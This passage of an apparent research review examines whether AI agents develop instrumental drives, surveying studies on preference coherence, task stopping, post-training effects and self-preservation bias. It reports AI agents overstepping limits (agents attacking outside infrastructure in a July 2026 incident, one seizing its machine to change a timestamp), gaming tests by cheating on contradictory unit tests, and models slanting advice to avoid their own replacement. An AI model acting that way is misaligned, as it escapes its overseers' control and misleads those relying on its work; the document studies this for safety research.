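In most of these studies, the model's answer had no consequences. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) compared models' general principles with their choices in concrete scenarios, but the scenarios were hypothetical. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) instead required 20 models to perform the tasks they chose. Peter Salib, whose argument about self-improvement appears above, was one of the supervisors of that study.

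In one experiment, each model made 900 choices between questions and then answered the ones it chose. More capable models were less likely to have cycles in their preferences (a correlation of −0.67). This reproduces the trend Mazeika found, with newer models and real tasks.

Some of the trend may come from weak models that favour whichever option is listed first. When the options are shuffled, a model that always picks the first one looks as inconsistent as a model that chooses at random. Without the six models that had the strongest bias, the correlation weakened to −0.60. The correlation between the models' ranks weakened to −0.43, which could be due to chance. In a second experiment with professional tasks, removing the biased models left a correlation of −0.25, too weak to distinguish from no trend.

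Wang and colleagues reply that choosing by position is incoherent whatever the cause. That is fair, but a weak model that stops choosing the first option every time isn't much closer to being Omohundro's maximizer. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), Yamin and colleagues also studied revealed preferences and found only moderate coherence.

The preferences that Wang and colleagues found have little to do with resources. Models preferred shorter versions of tedious tasks such as sorting words, and more capable models had a stronger preference. Models also avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. An agent with these preferences might be more inclined to avoid a tedious task, such as processing 40,000 invoices, than to rent a second server for it.

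The researchers also gave models free time with a command line and web access. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical patterns, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. These sessions lasted at most ten turns and offered little worth acquiring, so they are weak evidence about what models would do with more time and more to acquire. But they show that a model can have fairly stable preferences without an evident interest in money or computing power.

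### Systematic and random errors

A system that consistently pursued the wrong goal should fail in the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this idea to study models' mistakes. The team, which included Anthropic researchers, generally ran models at least 30 times on each task and split their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

A model's error can be split into bias, the systematic distance between its average result and the correct one, and variance, the random scatter of individual results around that average. Hägele and colleagues call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence".

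Suppose two models write programs that fail 20% of their tests on average. The first always fails the same tests, so its error is entirely systematic and its incoherence is 0%. The second fails every test in a random one-fifth of its runs. Its squared bias is 0.2² = 0.04 and its variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so its incoherence is 80%.

On multiple-choice questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, errors became more random as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Among the Qwen3 models tested, which had up to 32 billion weights, larger models' errors were more systematic on easy questions but tended to be more random on the hardest ones, though this second trend was noisy.

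Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that finds the minimum of a function step by step. Larger networks reduced their bias faster than their variance. They seem to have learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps. The researchers argue that it takes considerable effort to turn a system as flexible as a language model into an optimizer, and that random errors build up over a long task unless something corrects them. They expect advanced AI to cause something like industrial accidents more often than it steadily pursues a goal of its own.

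RobertM (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that this conclusion goes too far, because the technical meaning of "incoherence" differs from the ordinary one and the experiments would not justify forecasts about future alignment whatever their results. The arithmetic supports the first objection. If the second model in the example improved until it failed each test only once in ten runs, its total error would halve but its incoherence would rise from 80% to 90%, even though few people would call it a less coherent programmer.

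The link with longer reasoning is also hard to interpret. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* points out that the main experiment sorts questions by how long models reason about them, and models reason longer about harder questions. Hägele and colleagues also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, and found that errors were more random in the longer attempts, though accuracy was similar. This rules out differences between questions as the explanation, but a model may reason longer because it is already confused. Giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced the randomness of their errors in most cases, and combining several answers reduced it much more.

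*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that the measure combines failures with different causes and remedies. A commenter on RobertM's essay finds it absurd to suggest that agents are becoming less coherent while they complete ever longer tasks. But both can happen at once, since a model may fail less often while its remaining failures become more random. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents pursued a common aim, although other agents, nearly all copies of the same model, refused to take part.

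A system can become less coherent without becoming less effective. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* describes researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein's proposal that an agent's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. If total capability doubles while that fraction falls from 60% to 40%, effective capability still rises by a third.

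The results are evidence that models' failures on ordinary tasks don't usually come from a stable hidden goal. They are weaker evidence about reward hacking, because Hägele and colleagues chose tasks in which they believed the target was correct. The researchers worry that when training rewards the wrong thing, systematic error could dominate as models improve. Hacker-Opus, which Anthropic trained on environments it could game, showed how consistent reward hacking can be.

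### Do the rankings guide action?

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models work harder for outcomes they say they prefer. They first repeated Mazeika's procedure on seven models, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports, and to translate Chinese texts. In each prompt, they told the model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its work won a competition. The model had ranked that outcome either high or low.

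AI judges compared the results without being told which outcome was at stake. Work for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models were capable of better work, since what they produced after a direct appeal to make an effort won 76.8% of comparisons with what they produced without one. Consequences also had some effect, as work for a sponsor with a harmful cause won only 40.5% of comparisons with unsponsored work.

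So a ranking can predict a model's answers very well without affecting how hard it works. A conscientious translator wouldn't do a worse job for a sponsor whose cause they liked less, so the result may reflect the model's assistant character more than a lack of values. Zhou and Ackerman cite related work by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their donation advice and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on their performance.

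A model's questionnaire answers about money may be an especially poor guide to whether it would acquire any. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated models' preferences from their answers and used them to predict the final rounds of economic games, where players no longer have to plan ahead. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model itself received.

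A better test would give agents repeated chances to act on their preferences while working on other tasks. Researchers could first let an agent choose between jobs that it then has to do, and fit a ranking to those choices. They would then give it invoices to process, manuals to translate and deliveries to schedule. Each task would have two equally good methods, and a note in the files would mention that the choice of method also determined the agent's next job. If the ranking guides its actions, the agent should usually pick the method that leads to the job it prefers. It should also accept a longer delay for a job it ranks much higher than for one it ranks slightly higher.

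If one ranking predicted these choices in all three tasks, and predicted them better in more capable models, that would be much stronger evidence of growing coherence than consistent answers to questions. If the ranking predicted 94% of the model's answers but only half of its actions, the consistency would mostly be limited to how the model answers questions.

Researchers could test whether agents repair their own preferences by finding a cycle among three jobs in an agent's choices and running a real money pump. They would charge the agent one credit each time it swapped a job for one it preferred, so after three trades it would have its original job back and three fewer credits. The agent could spend credits only on choosing its own jobs, so that saving them wouldn't simply be a service to its user. It could also keep a record of its trades and edit its own instructions, but the researchers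 wouldn't suggest that it do either. If the agent noticed the loss and wrote itself a fixed ranking of the jobs, it would be doing what Omohundro predicted. If it instead wrote a rule against accepting anything worse than what it had already given up, it would have found Thornley's way of avoiding the loss without a utility function.

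## Why do agents stop when a task is done, and when do they not?

An agent that considers its task finished has no further use for money or servers. Bostrom doubted that a maximizer would ever reach that point, even with a limited goal. An early version of his argument used the agent that kept recounting its 32 paperclips. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the agent is told to make exactly one million paperclips, and it can never rule out that it miscounted or that its memory is wrong. According to *Superintelligence 12*, an online reading group's summary, such an agent always gains more by becoming more certain than by doing nothing. Better sensors and more computers would increase its certainty, so even a small task could create an unlimited demand for resources.

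### What another count is worth

Suppose the agent is 99.9% sure that it has made exactly a million paperclips. Counting again and correcting any error would raise this to 99.99%. If success is worth 1, the extra count is worth 0.9999 − 0.999 = 0.0009. If there is no penalty for counting, the agent counts again. The next count may be worth only 0.00009, but this is still more than zero, so the agent never stops. If each count carries a penalty of 0.001, the agent stops at once.

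More generally, if the remaining doubt is d and each count removes nine-tenths of it, a count is worth 0.9d, and the agent continues while 0.9d exceeds the penalty for counting. Making the penalty a thousand times smaller, at 0.000001 per count, leads to only three more counts. Even a tiny penalty therefore ends the checking fairly soon.

But a downside gives an agent a reason to stop only if the agent cares about it. An agent that values only paperclips wouldn't care how much it harmed people by turning a continent into computers. It could still have a reason to stop, because checking can go wrong. If one count in 1,000 leads it to "correct" a total that was right, another count lowers the chance of a correct total by about 0.001 through such mistakes and raises it by 0.0009 by catching real errors. Seizing a factory to build better sensors could also provoke people into destroying the paperclips.

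Language models sometimes get worse results by continuing to work. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) distinguishes reasoning that is only wasteful from reasoning that does harm, where a model reaches the correct answer and then abandons it. A more capable agent could check its work with less risk of this, so the problem may shrink as models improve.

A deadline is a more reliable limit. If the order is for a million paperclips by midnight, nothing the agent does after midnight can change whether it succeeded, and counting the paperclips again is useless unless it values certainty for its own sake. Gallow's agent with the quart of milk has no deadline, so even after the delivery it could still have a reason to make sure that it had really delivered the milk.

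### How current agents end a task

*The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) found that many agent frameworks rely on the model to decide when the work is over. They stop when the model gives a signal, such as a command meaning "done" or a reply that requests no further action. Developers can instead write a separate check that the work is complete, but each task needs a new one.

The model produces this signal the same way it produces the rest of its output. At each step it assigns a probability to everything that could come next, including ending. It has learned from an enormous number of examples that end, such as answered questions and program repairs followed by a short summary. When an agent has processed 40,000 invoices and saved the spreadsheet, its record of the work resembles those examples just before they finish, so it is likely to write a short report and stop.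 This process doesn't require the agent to estimate the chance that a row is wrong, or to weigh that chance against the effort of checking again.

Reinforcement learning can strengthen an agent's habit of stopping when a task is done. The agent usually gets no reward for work it does after completing the task, and may get none at all if it runs out of time before submitting a result. If it still doesn't stop, the limit on time or cost ends the run.

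An agent can signal that it is done when the result is still far from what the task requires. In one of Wang, Wang and Wu's examples, a GPT model was repairing a customer's internet connection, which had to reach at least 200 megabits per second. The model measured 27.5 and declared the job done, and the software ended the run. An agent maximizing its chance of success would probably have kept working.

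### Stopping too early

In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran a test that resembles Bostrom's paperclip order. Agents had to find a set number of different items in software projects, such as source files or documentation pages that fitted a description. A program confirmed each valid item. Two commercial programming agents, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4, each succeeded on seven of nine tasks when the target was 50 items and on three of nine when it was 100. Adding a checklist to the instructions didn't improve either result.

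GPT-5.4 did worse in a simpler setup. Over 36 tasks with targets from 10 to 100, it succeeded 17% of the time. In 58% of runs it gave up or turned to the user before reaching the target, and in the other 25% it ran out of steps. When the software blocked it from finishing early, its success rate rose only to 22%, because it kept submitting items it had already submitted. Giving it a record of its earlier actions raised the rate to 72%.

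These agents came nowhere near checking their work endlessly, but losing track of the work is a different reason to stop than being satisfied with it. Better memory could remove this kind of restraint, and developers have good reason to remove it because customers want the other 50 items finished.

Developers can keep agents from stopping too early by demanding evidence that the task is done. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents started from points where the work was incomplete but could still be finished. Agents stopped without adequate support in 40 of 66 cases under one controlling program, and never under another that required checked evidence of completion, although this requirement had drawbacks. An agent that has to prove it has finished is a little closer to Bostrom's machine, but the developer still decides how much proof is enough.

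The newest models may already be slower to declare a task complete. Wang, Wang and Wu asked models doing customer service to end each message with a label for the stage the task had reached, then compared the labels with the actual state of the system. In the middle of a task, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 labelled fewer than 12% of their messages correctly, usually naming a stage they had already passed, while Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 labelled at least 74% correctly. But once the task was complete, those three were right only 48% to 64% of the time, and all their wrong labels were for earlier stages.

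This could be a sign of leftover doubt or just ordinary caution. The models did worse when the customer hadn't yet said the problem was solved, or when the task ended by passing the customer to a person, and a careful employee might not call either case closed.

### Checking too much

Reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, often keep reasoning after they have settled on an answer. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) tested five models on five benchmarks and found the earliest step at which each model would already have given its final answer. Between 41% and 52% of the reasoning came after that step. According to *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025), most reasoning models with public weights keep checking a correct answer when they could already be confident enough in it.

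Some of this extra work is useful, because a model that reaches the right answer early has not yet confirmed it. The step where it could have stopped is clear only in hindsight. The pattern also depends on the task. *Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models through Graph Algorithm Problems* (2026) found that models seldom continued for long after correctly answering problems about networks, though checking took up a substantial part of their reasoning along the way.

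Bostrom's arithmetic may help to explain the habit, even if no model performs it. Suppose a second check raises accuracy from 90% to 93%, and training rewards only correct answers, at one point each. Training then favours the second check, and any later check that helps at all. If developers deduct more than 0.03 points for each check, training favours stopping after the first. Developers can therefore shorten reasoning by penalising length, but in Bostrom's example there is nobody to set such a penalty.

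A model that spends twice as long as necessary checking its work still stops. It checks with the computing time it already has, and so far there is little sign that doubts about a finished answer lead agents to acquire more computing time. On very long exploration tasks, *UltraHorizon* (2025) found that some models submitted their results too early and others too late.

### Agents that would not give up

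The strongest evidence against a general tendency to stop comes from the cybersecurity tests that led to the Hugging Face incident in July 2026. OpenAI reports that its models rarely gave up on any task, even though 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model and the test's creators thought some might be impossible. A given unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as a solved one to come up on the agents' message board.

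Harder tasks and longer reasoning both made agents more likely to use the board and join in the attacks. OpenAI had let some agents reason for far longer than its products permit, to measure the most they could do. An agent with a shorter limit would have reached it while still trying permitted methods.

Many agents also kept working for days after they had an answer because they mistakenly believed the scorer would check how they got it. OpenAI found that this extra work did not improve their scores.

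These agents resemble Bostrom's paperclip-counting machine, but they had a large doubt about whether they had succeeded, while his argument concerns a doubt that shrinks towards zero. If an agent thinks there is a 70% chance that the scorer will reject its answer, and a 10% chance that more work would fix this, continuing is worth 0.07. That is almost 80 times as much as the extra count in the paperclip example. An ordinary person might also keep working under those conditions, but would not break into another company to do so.

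The agents had an answer, but as far as they knew, it hadn't passed. Their conduct shows that an agent can go to great lengths when it has no clear sign of success and more effort seems to have no downside. It doesn't show that agents keep going when they believe a task is finished. Many real tasks also lack a clear sign of success. An agent asked to make a website popular or a program secure may never receive a message that the job is complete.

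Training had probably encouraged the persistence. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post showing a particular update time, but the website had no way to set the time. The agent took control of its machine and changed the time, and training rewarded it. OpenAI tries to repair faulty tasks, but it runs too many tasks to catch every fault. If an impossible task remains and is scored only on the result, an agent may get full marks for breaking the rules but will get none for reporting the fault.

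### Rewarding agents for stopping

Giving agents an acceptable way to stop can reduce cheating, even without retraining. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed the automatic tests for programming problems to contradict the written instructions. It told models to follow the instructions, so they could pass the tests only by cheating. On one set of realistic problems, GPT-5 cheated in 54% of cases and o3 in 49%. When models could instead end the run by flagging the problem for a person, those rates fell to 9% and 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

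Whether the models stopped also evidently depended a great deal on whether the instructions told them they could. On a set of simpler problems, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under loose instructions, but only 1% of the time when the researchers told it to stop and explain any flaw it found in the tests. For o3, the same change reduced cheating from more than 85% to 33%.

After the July incident, OpenAI said it would build more of this into training. It is expanding its use of graders that score how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did. These graders reward an agent for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely when necessary.

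The size of that reward matters. Suppose an agent thinks there is a probability q that its task is impossible. If it stops, it earns s when the task really is impossible and nothing otherwise. If it continues, it earns 1 point with probability p when the task is possible, and nothing when it isn't. Stopping has the higher expected score when

q > p/(p + s)

With p at 0.5 and s at 1, the agent should stop once it is more than one-third sure that the task is impossible. With s at 0.1, it should stop only once it is more than 83% sure. A large reward for stopping makes agents give up on difficult tasks they could have completed, while a small one keeps them working on impossible ones. If an agent has a one-in-five chance of getting full marks on an impossible task by cheating, a reward of 0.1 will never make stopping worthwhile.

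Grading also requires knowing which tasks are impossible. OpenAI can deliberately make some tasks impossible and reward agents for noticing. But it can't be sure whether a task that no model has solved is impossible, and the July agents caused most of the trouble on tasks of that kind.

Early results look good. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a new test, based on the July incident, of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Zero failures in 100 runs would still be consistent with a true rate of about 3%, which would mean many agents going beyond their target in a test the size of July's. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also says that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable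 in other settings. Staying within the target doesn't show that an agent will stop, either, because it could respect every limit and still work on a hopeless task until its budget ran out.

### Would agents still stop if they had more time?

Agents may have learned a general rule to stop when a task is done, which they apply in any setting. Or they may stop because their tasks have been short, with clear endings and tight budgets, in which case they could stop less reliably as developers give them tasks that last weeks instead of hours.

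Some evidence supports the second possibility. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) asked language models to keep quantities at target levels over long runs, where too much was as bad as too little. The models sometimes switched to pushing one quantity ever higher, much as a runaway maximizer would. They may have been repeating a pattern in their own earlier actions rather than maximizing anything, but either behavior would produce too much of that quantity.

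The July results also suggest this, since agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to leave their tasks. However, those agents may also have been trying harder. Researchers could separate the effects of effort and time by keeping a model's effort setting the same and changing only how long it has to work.

The agent with the invoices would suit such a test. Researchers would give it an hour, a day or a month more than the job needs, along with a program that checks the spreadsheet for errors. When the agent reported that it had finished, the software would give it another turn instead of ending the run, so the work would stop only if the agent chose to stop. The researchers would deduct a small amount from its score for each check, and vary the amount.

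An agent that weighs its doubt against the price of a check, as in the paperclip example, should make about one more check each time that price falls tenfold, while an agent following a habit should make roughly the same number at any price. In some runs, the researchers would also tell the agent that a second examiner might reject correct work without giving a reason. This would recreate the July agents' doubt in a setting with nothing to attack.

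Researchers should test separately whether an agent obeys an order to stop, because an agent could obey one and still never stop by itself, or stop promptly when it has finished but ignore an interruption. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) offers a simple design, in which researchers tell the agent to halt after its first or second command, while work remains, and count the commands it issues afterwards.

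If agents from several developers handed in the spreadsheet, made one or two checks and left the rest of the month unused, even when they expected a second examiner, stopping would look like a stable property. If the extra work grew with the time available, the shortness of earlier tasks would explain much of why agents stopped. If an agent spent the month renting servers to recheck the invoices, its behavior would closely match Bostrom's argument.

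## Does assistant training suppress the drives?

Assistant training may be the reason an agent completes a spreadsheet task and leaves spare servers alone. But "suppress" can mean several things. Training may restrain the agent's existing tendency to gather resources, or the agent may never have learned such a tendency. Training may also have taught it only to avoid expressing a wish for resources, without changing what it does.

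If training suppresses a tendency, further training of a different kind or a change of instructions could bring it back. A model that never had the tendency would first have to learn it. If a model has learned only what not to say, interviews and questionnaires will make it look safer than it is.

### One model at 16 points in its training

In October 2026, Alparslan and colleagues published a study that followed one model through post-training. They chose OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small reasoning model with seven billion weights, because its developers had released copies saved during training. The model learned first from examples, then from pairs of better and worse replies (preference training), and finally through reinforcement learning. The researchers tested 16 copies: one from the end of each of the first two stages, 13 saved during reinforcement learning, and the finished model.

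Each copy responded to the same 76 written scenarios from *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025). The scenarios concern evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to be aligned and deceiving people. GPT-4o scored each reply from 0 to 1 for drive-like reasoning, and a score of 0.5 or more counted as positive.

| Point in training | Replies with drive-like reasoning |
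|---|---|
| After supervised training | 25.0% |
| After preference training | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 1,375 | 17.1% |
| Finished model | 11.8% |

Between the end of supervised training and the finished model, drive-like reasoning disappeared in 13 scenarios and appeared in three. If changes were equally likely in both directions, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. The paper's abstract gives p-values of 0.015 and 0.03 for its two tests of the fall, while the body gives 0.009 and 0.02. All four are below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the discrepancy doesn't change the conclusion. The rise after preference training is less certain. Drive-like reasoning appeared in 18 scenarios and disappeared in eight, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about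 8% of the time.

The fall is also smaller than it looks from the percentages. The average score fell by about a quarter, from 0.303 to 0.224, while the share of positives fell by more than half. Some replies probably moved from just above the cut-off to just below it.

A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on 69% of replies on average, but this overstates its support for GPT-4o's results. The two judges agreed on 75.0% of replies after supervised training and 88.2% at the end, exactly the shares that GPT-4o had cleared. A judge that cleared every reply would produce the same figures. At both points, the average gap between the judges' scores also equals GPT-4o's average score. The simplest explanation is that Gemini scored all of these replies zero, in which case only GPT-4o's scores show the fall.

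*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) provides some support from a different test. It reports that OLMo 3 models' unsafe answers to harmful requests also rose after preference training and fell during reinforcement learning on one benchmark.

The length of the replies may explain part of the fall. Alparslan and colleagues cut off every reply at 1,024 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers' report, records that replies grew longer during reinforcement learning. Replies from later copies may therefore have been cut off before they described what the model would do, leaving the judge no plan to mark as bad. Rerunning the test without the limit would show whether this happened.

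The scenarios are a weak test of the predicted drives. In one, an AI organising a climate conference is asked how it would handle sceptics, "including any steps you might take that humans may not immediately notice". A model that describes covert steps in reply is partly following the prompt. None of the six categories is specifically about money or computing power, and the model only had to describe its plans. The researchers also didn't test the base model, so their results can't show whether supervised training had already changed the rate.

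### Why did the rate fall?

Alparslan and colleagues suggest that training on problems with checkable answers rewards narrow reasoning and gives a model little reason to seek power. They also suggest that limits on how far a model can drift from its starting point may have helped. The second explanation doesn't fit this model well, because *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the model's reinforcement learning included no penalty for drift. The model's developers also rewarded the general quality of replies, not just correct answers, which could have made the replies more acceptable to a judge.

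A version with 32 billion weights showed a similar fall, from 35.5% to 22.4%, although the researchers tested it only at the two endpoints. The larger model had the higher rate at both endpoints, as the capability explanation would predict, but two sizes of one model are too few to establish a trend.

He and colleagues, however, found more drive-like reasoning in models trained directly by reinforcement learning, such as OpenAI's o1, than in models trained on human feedback. Those models differed in many ways besides the type of training, whereas Alparslan and colleagues compared copies of one model. When the models were tested may also explain some of the disagreement. A researcher who compared OLMo-3 before reinforcement learning with the copy at step 200 would have agreed with He and colleagues, but one who compared it with the finished model would have concluded the opposite.

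Reinforcement learning can also have the opposite effect when a model has tools. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes a training run that contributed to the main model in the July incident. During that run, agents increasingly probed parts of their environment outside the task. OLMo-3 mostly learned to solve written problems, which gave it little to probe. An agent with tools can earn rewards by overstepping, as the one that changed a post's update time did.

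### What models learn to say

The 2022 study by Perez and colleagues linked training on human feedback to a stated wish to avoid shutdown, but it linked a stated wish for resources mainly to model size. The study is therefore poor evidence that this training creates a wish for resources.

In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic found that the effect of such training depends on which replies it rewards. They started with a 175-billion-weight model that had some helpfulness training, and trained several copies further. All the copies received the same prompts, but the training scored their replies differently. One copy learned to be helpful and avoid ordinary harms, such as toxic language or advice on crime. Others learned to give the kind of reply that an AI judge considered best for humanity.

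When asked questions from Perez and colleagues' work, the copies trained to do what was best for humanity were significantly less likely to express a wish for power, wealth or survival. The copy trained against ordinary harms hadn't adequately learned to avoid such statements. Teaching a model not to be rude or help criminals evidently doesn't ensure that it will deny having ambitions of its own.

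But the copies with the best results also answered "no" to nearly every statement about a belief, desire or ideology. A model that answers "no" to everything will answer "no" to a statement about wanting money, even if it would take money when given the chance. Kundu and colleagues stress that they measured the answers models tend to give, and don't assume that the models have desires.

Models' denials can also depend on how long they reason. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) found that Claude Sonnet 4 flatly denied any preference for self-preservation when it answered without extended reasoning, but qualified its answers more when it reasoned for longer. In the longer answers, it often questioned whether such a preference would be real or just simulated, so the change doesn't necessarily show that the model had been hiding a preference.

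*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models' advice changed with their role, rather than relying on their stated wishes. In each of 1,000 scenarios, a model had to recommend whether to replace an installed AI system with one that scored slightly better. It saw the same figures twice, once as the installed system and once as the proposed replacement. The researchers counted how often a model recommended keeping the installed system when it was that system, but replacing it when it was the proposed replacement.

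Two versions of Qwen3-30B with the same base model differed greatly. The Instruct version switched its advice in its own favour in 76.6% of scenarios, and the Thinking version in 33.2%. Choosing at random would give 25%, but it would also produce equally many switches against the model's own role, and those were extremely rare. Opening the prompt with a reminder to be honest, helpful and harmless made almost no difference. Telling the models they were being evaluated lowered the Thinking version's rate to 19.7% but left the Instruct version's about the same.

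A model told that it is the installed system may argue for that system as a lawyer argues for a client, so the switches don't establish a drive to survive. A low rate isn't always reassuring either, because Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had the lowest at 3.5%, often agreed in a related test to be replaced by models with worse published scores. To show that training had taught a model to deny the tendency without removing it, researchers would also have to ask the same model directly whether it has the tendency and compare its answer with its choices.

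The method would work for resources too. Researchers could ask an agent to divide ten spare servers between invoices and translations, first while it was working on the invoices and then while it was working on the translations. If it always gave most of the servers to whichever job it was doing but denied wanting extra capacity, its statements would be a poor guide to its behaviour.

### What a model never learned

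Some restraint may come from the text a model was trained on before assistant training. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on similar text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The models then chose between two actions in scenarios about AI systems. The bad action was always one that would help with many goals, for example by gaining resources or avoiding shutdown.

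The model trained on ordinary text chose the bad action 45% of the time, and the model trained on filtered text chose it 31% of the time. On a separate set of questions based on textbooks, the rates were 40% and 22%. Filtering moved both rates further from the 50% that guessing would give, but if it had only confused the model about AI, they should have moved closer. The first model seems to have learned from ordinary text to predict that AI systems behave badly.

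Adding text about AI systems that behaved well had a larger effect, lowering the rate from 45% to 9%. The researchers had written this text to match those questions, but the rate on the textbook questions, which it didn't cover, also fell, to 6%. Both models then received the same assistant training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the extra text still chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained only on ordinary text. Much of the difference therefore came from training before the assistant stage.

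Assistant training may have had little effect here because its safety examples focused on misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, rather than on AI systems that seek power. Tice and colleagues took these examples from OLMo 3's training.

A model trained on extra text about misbehaving AI started with the worst rate, 51%, but after assistant training it did better than the model trained on ordinary text. This complicates the idea that a model is safest if it never learns about bad behaviour. Tice and colleagues think that later training may more easily target a tendency that was learned clearly in pre-training. If they are right, a tendency that training has suppressed could sometimes be rarer than one that training never addressed. However, all of these models were small and only answered questions.

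### Models without the usual safety training

If safety training were holding back a strong drive, models without that training should show the drive more often. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a version of GPT-4o that never learned to refuse harmful requests, because its developers removed refusals from its training examples and then rewarded it for answering every query. It gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, but only in a few narrow areas, such as giving dangerous advice to a vulnerable user.

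This is some evidence that refusal training isn't what suppresses the drives. But the model had still learned to be a helpful assistant, which could restrain it in other ways. The test also used questions rather than long tasks with something to gain.

OLMo 3's developers also released RL-Zero models, which come closer to having no assistant training because they went straight from pre-training to reinforcement learning, without the supervised and preference stages. In the tests described above, the base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of harmful requests, and the finished reasoning model to 7.6%. The RL-Zero models ranged from 10.3%, for the one trained to follow instructions, to 55.7%, for the one trained on general tasks. Reinforcement learning can therefore make a model safer or less safe, depending on what it rewards. Nobody seems to have tested whether these models acquire more than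 their tasks need, although they are well suited to such a test.

Restraint learned in training can survive later training for helpfulness. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, used 144 simulated tasks in which an agent could do harm while carrying out a legitimate request, for example by deleting important files when a user asked for more disk space. All 19 open-weight models that Plaut tested did poorly on safety, because they usually acted at the first opportunity instead of finding out more.

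Plaut trained four of these models to act safely, then trained them to be helpful with no reward for safety. The models kept 84% of the safety they had gained, measured against models trained only to be helpful. The later training used comparisons between finished attempts, which is much gentler than weeks of reinforcement learning on nearly impossible tasks. Still, the result suggests that models don't automatically lose their restraint when developers start rewarding something else.

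Safety and helpfulness also tended to trade off against each other, regardless of the order of training. Asking the user before acting usually scored well on both, but the models didn't learn to do it consistently, even though the training data included examples. Developers who train an agent to be more helpful may therefore make it less restrained without intending to.

### Restraint in the setting

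The same model can behave very differently under different instructions. In *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, Hoscilowicz (2026) gave several Qwen3 models He and colleagues' 76 scenarios and ended each prompt with a short passage. The passage either encouraged the model to keep itself running and retain control of the resources it needed, or required openness and obedience to human overrides.

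| Qwen3-30B version | Drive-like replies when encouraged | Drive-like replies when discouraged |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 60.0% | 25.4% |
| Instruct | 81.7% | 2.8% |
| Thinking | 73.2% | 4.2% |

Post-training made the models better at restraining themselves when told to, but also more likely to express the drives when encouraged. In these results, training seems to have given the models a general readiness to follow instructions more than a fixed aversion to power. Hoscilowicz reports no results without an added passage, so we can't tell from the study what the models do by default.

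OpenAI found a similarly large effect in agents that could take real actions. After the July incident, it built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure outside its task while attempting the same kind of cybersecurity problem. OpenAI reports that this rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's system prompt and surrounding software. In the technical report, OpenAI describes the experiments as preliminary and compares the production version of Codex with the simpler prompts it uses for research models. The Codex system prompt includes instructions to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions.

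The model's weights were the same in both conditions, so much of the restraint that OpenAI's customers see may come from a setting that the July agents lacked. A developer who measures restraint only in the finished product could greatly overestimate how well the model would behave elsewhere.

Part of the restraint is in the model itself, because a prompt works only if the model has learned to follow it. Hoscilowicz's base model, which had no such training, still produced drive-like replies in a quarter of scenarios when the prompt discouraged them. Better training may also reduce the need for a prompt, since GPT-6 Astra stayed within its authorised target in OpenAI's test even without the production safeguards.

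Even a hundredfold drop can leave many incidents. If the rate fell from 50% to 0.5%, about 100 agents in a test of 20,000 would still go out of bounds. OpenAI says the tendency "can" fall this much, but not how much it usually falls. The prompt and the software also changed together, so it is unclear which had the larger effect. OpenAI could find out by testing each separately.

### How to tell the possibilities apart

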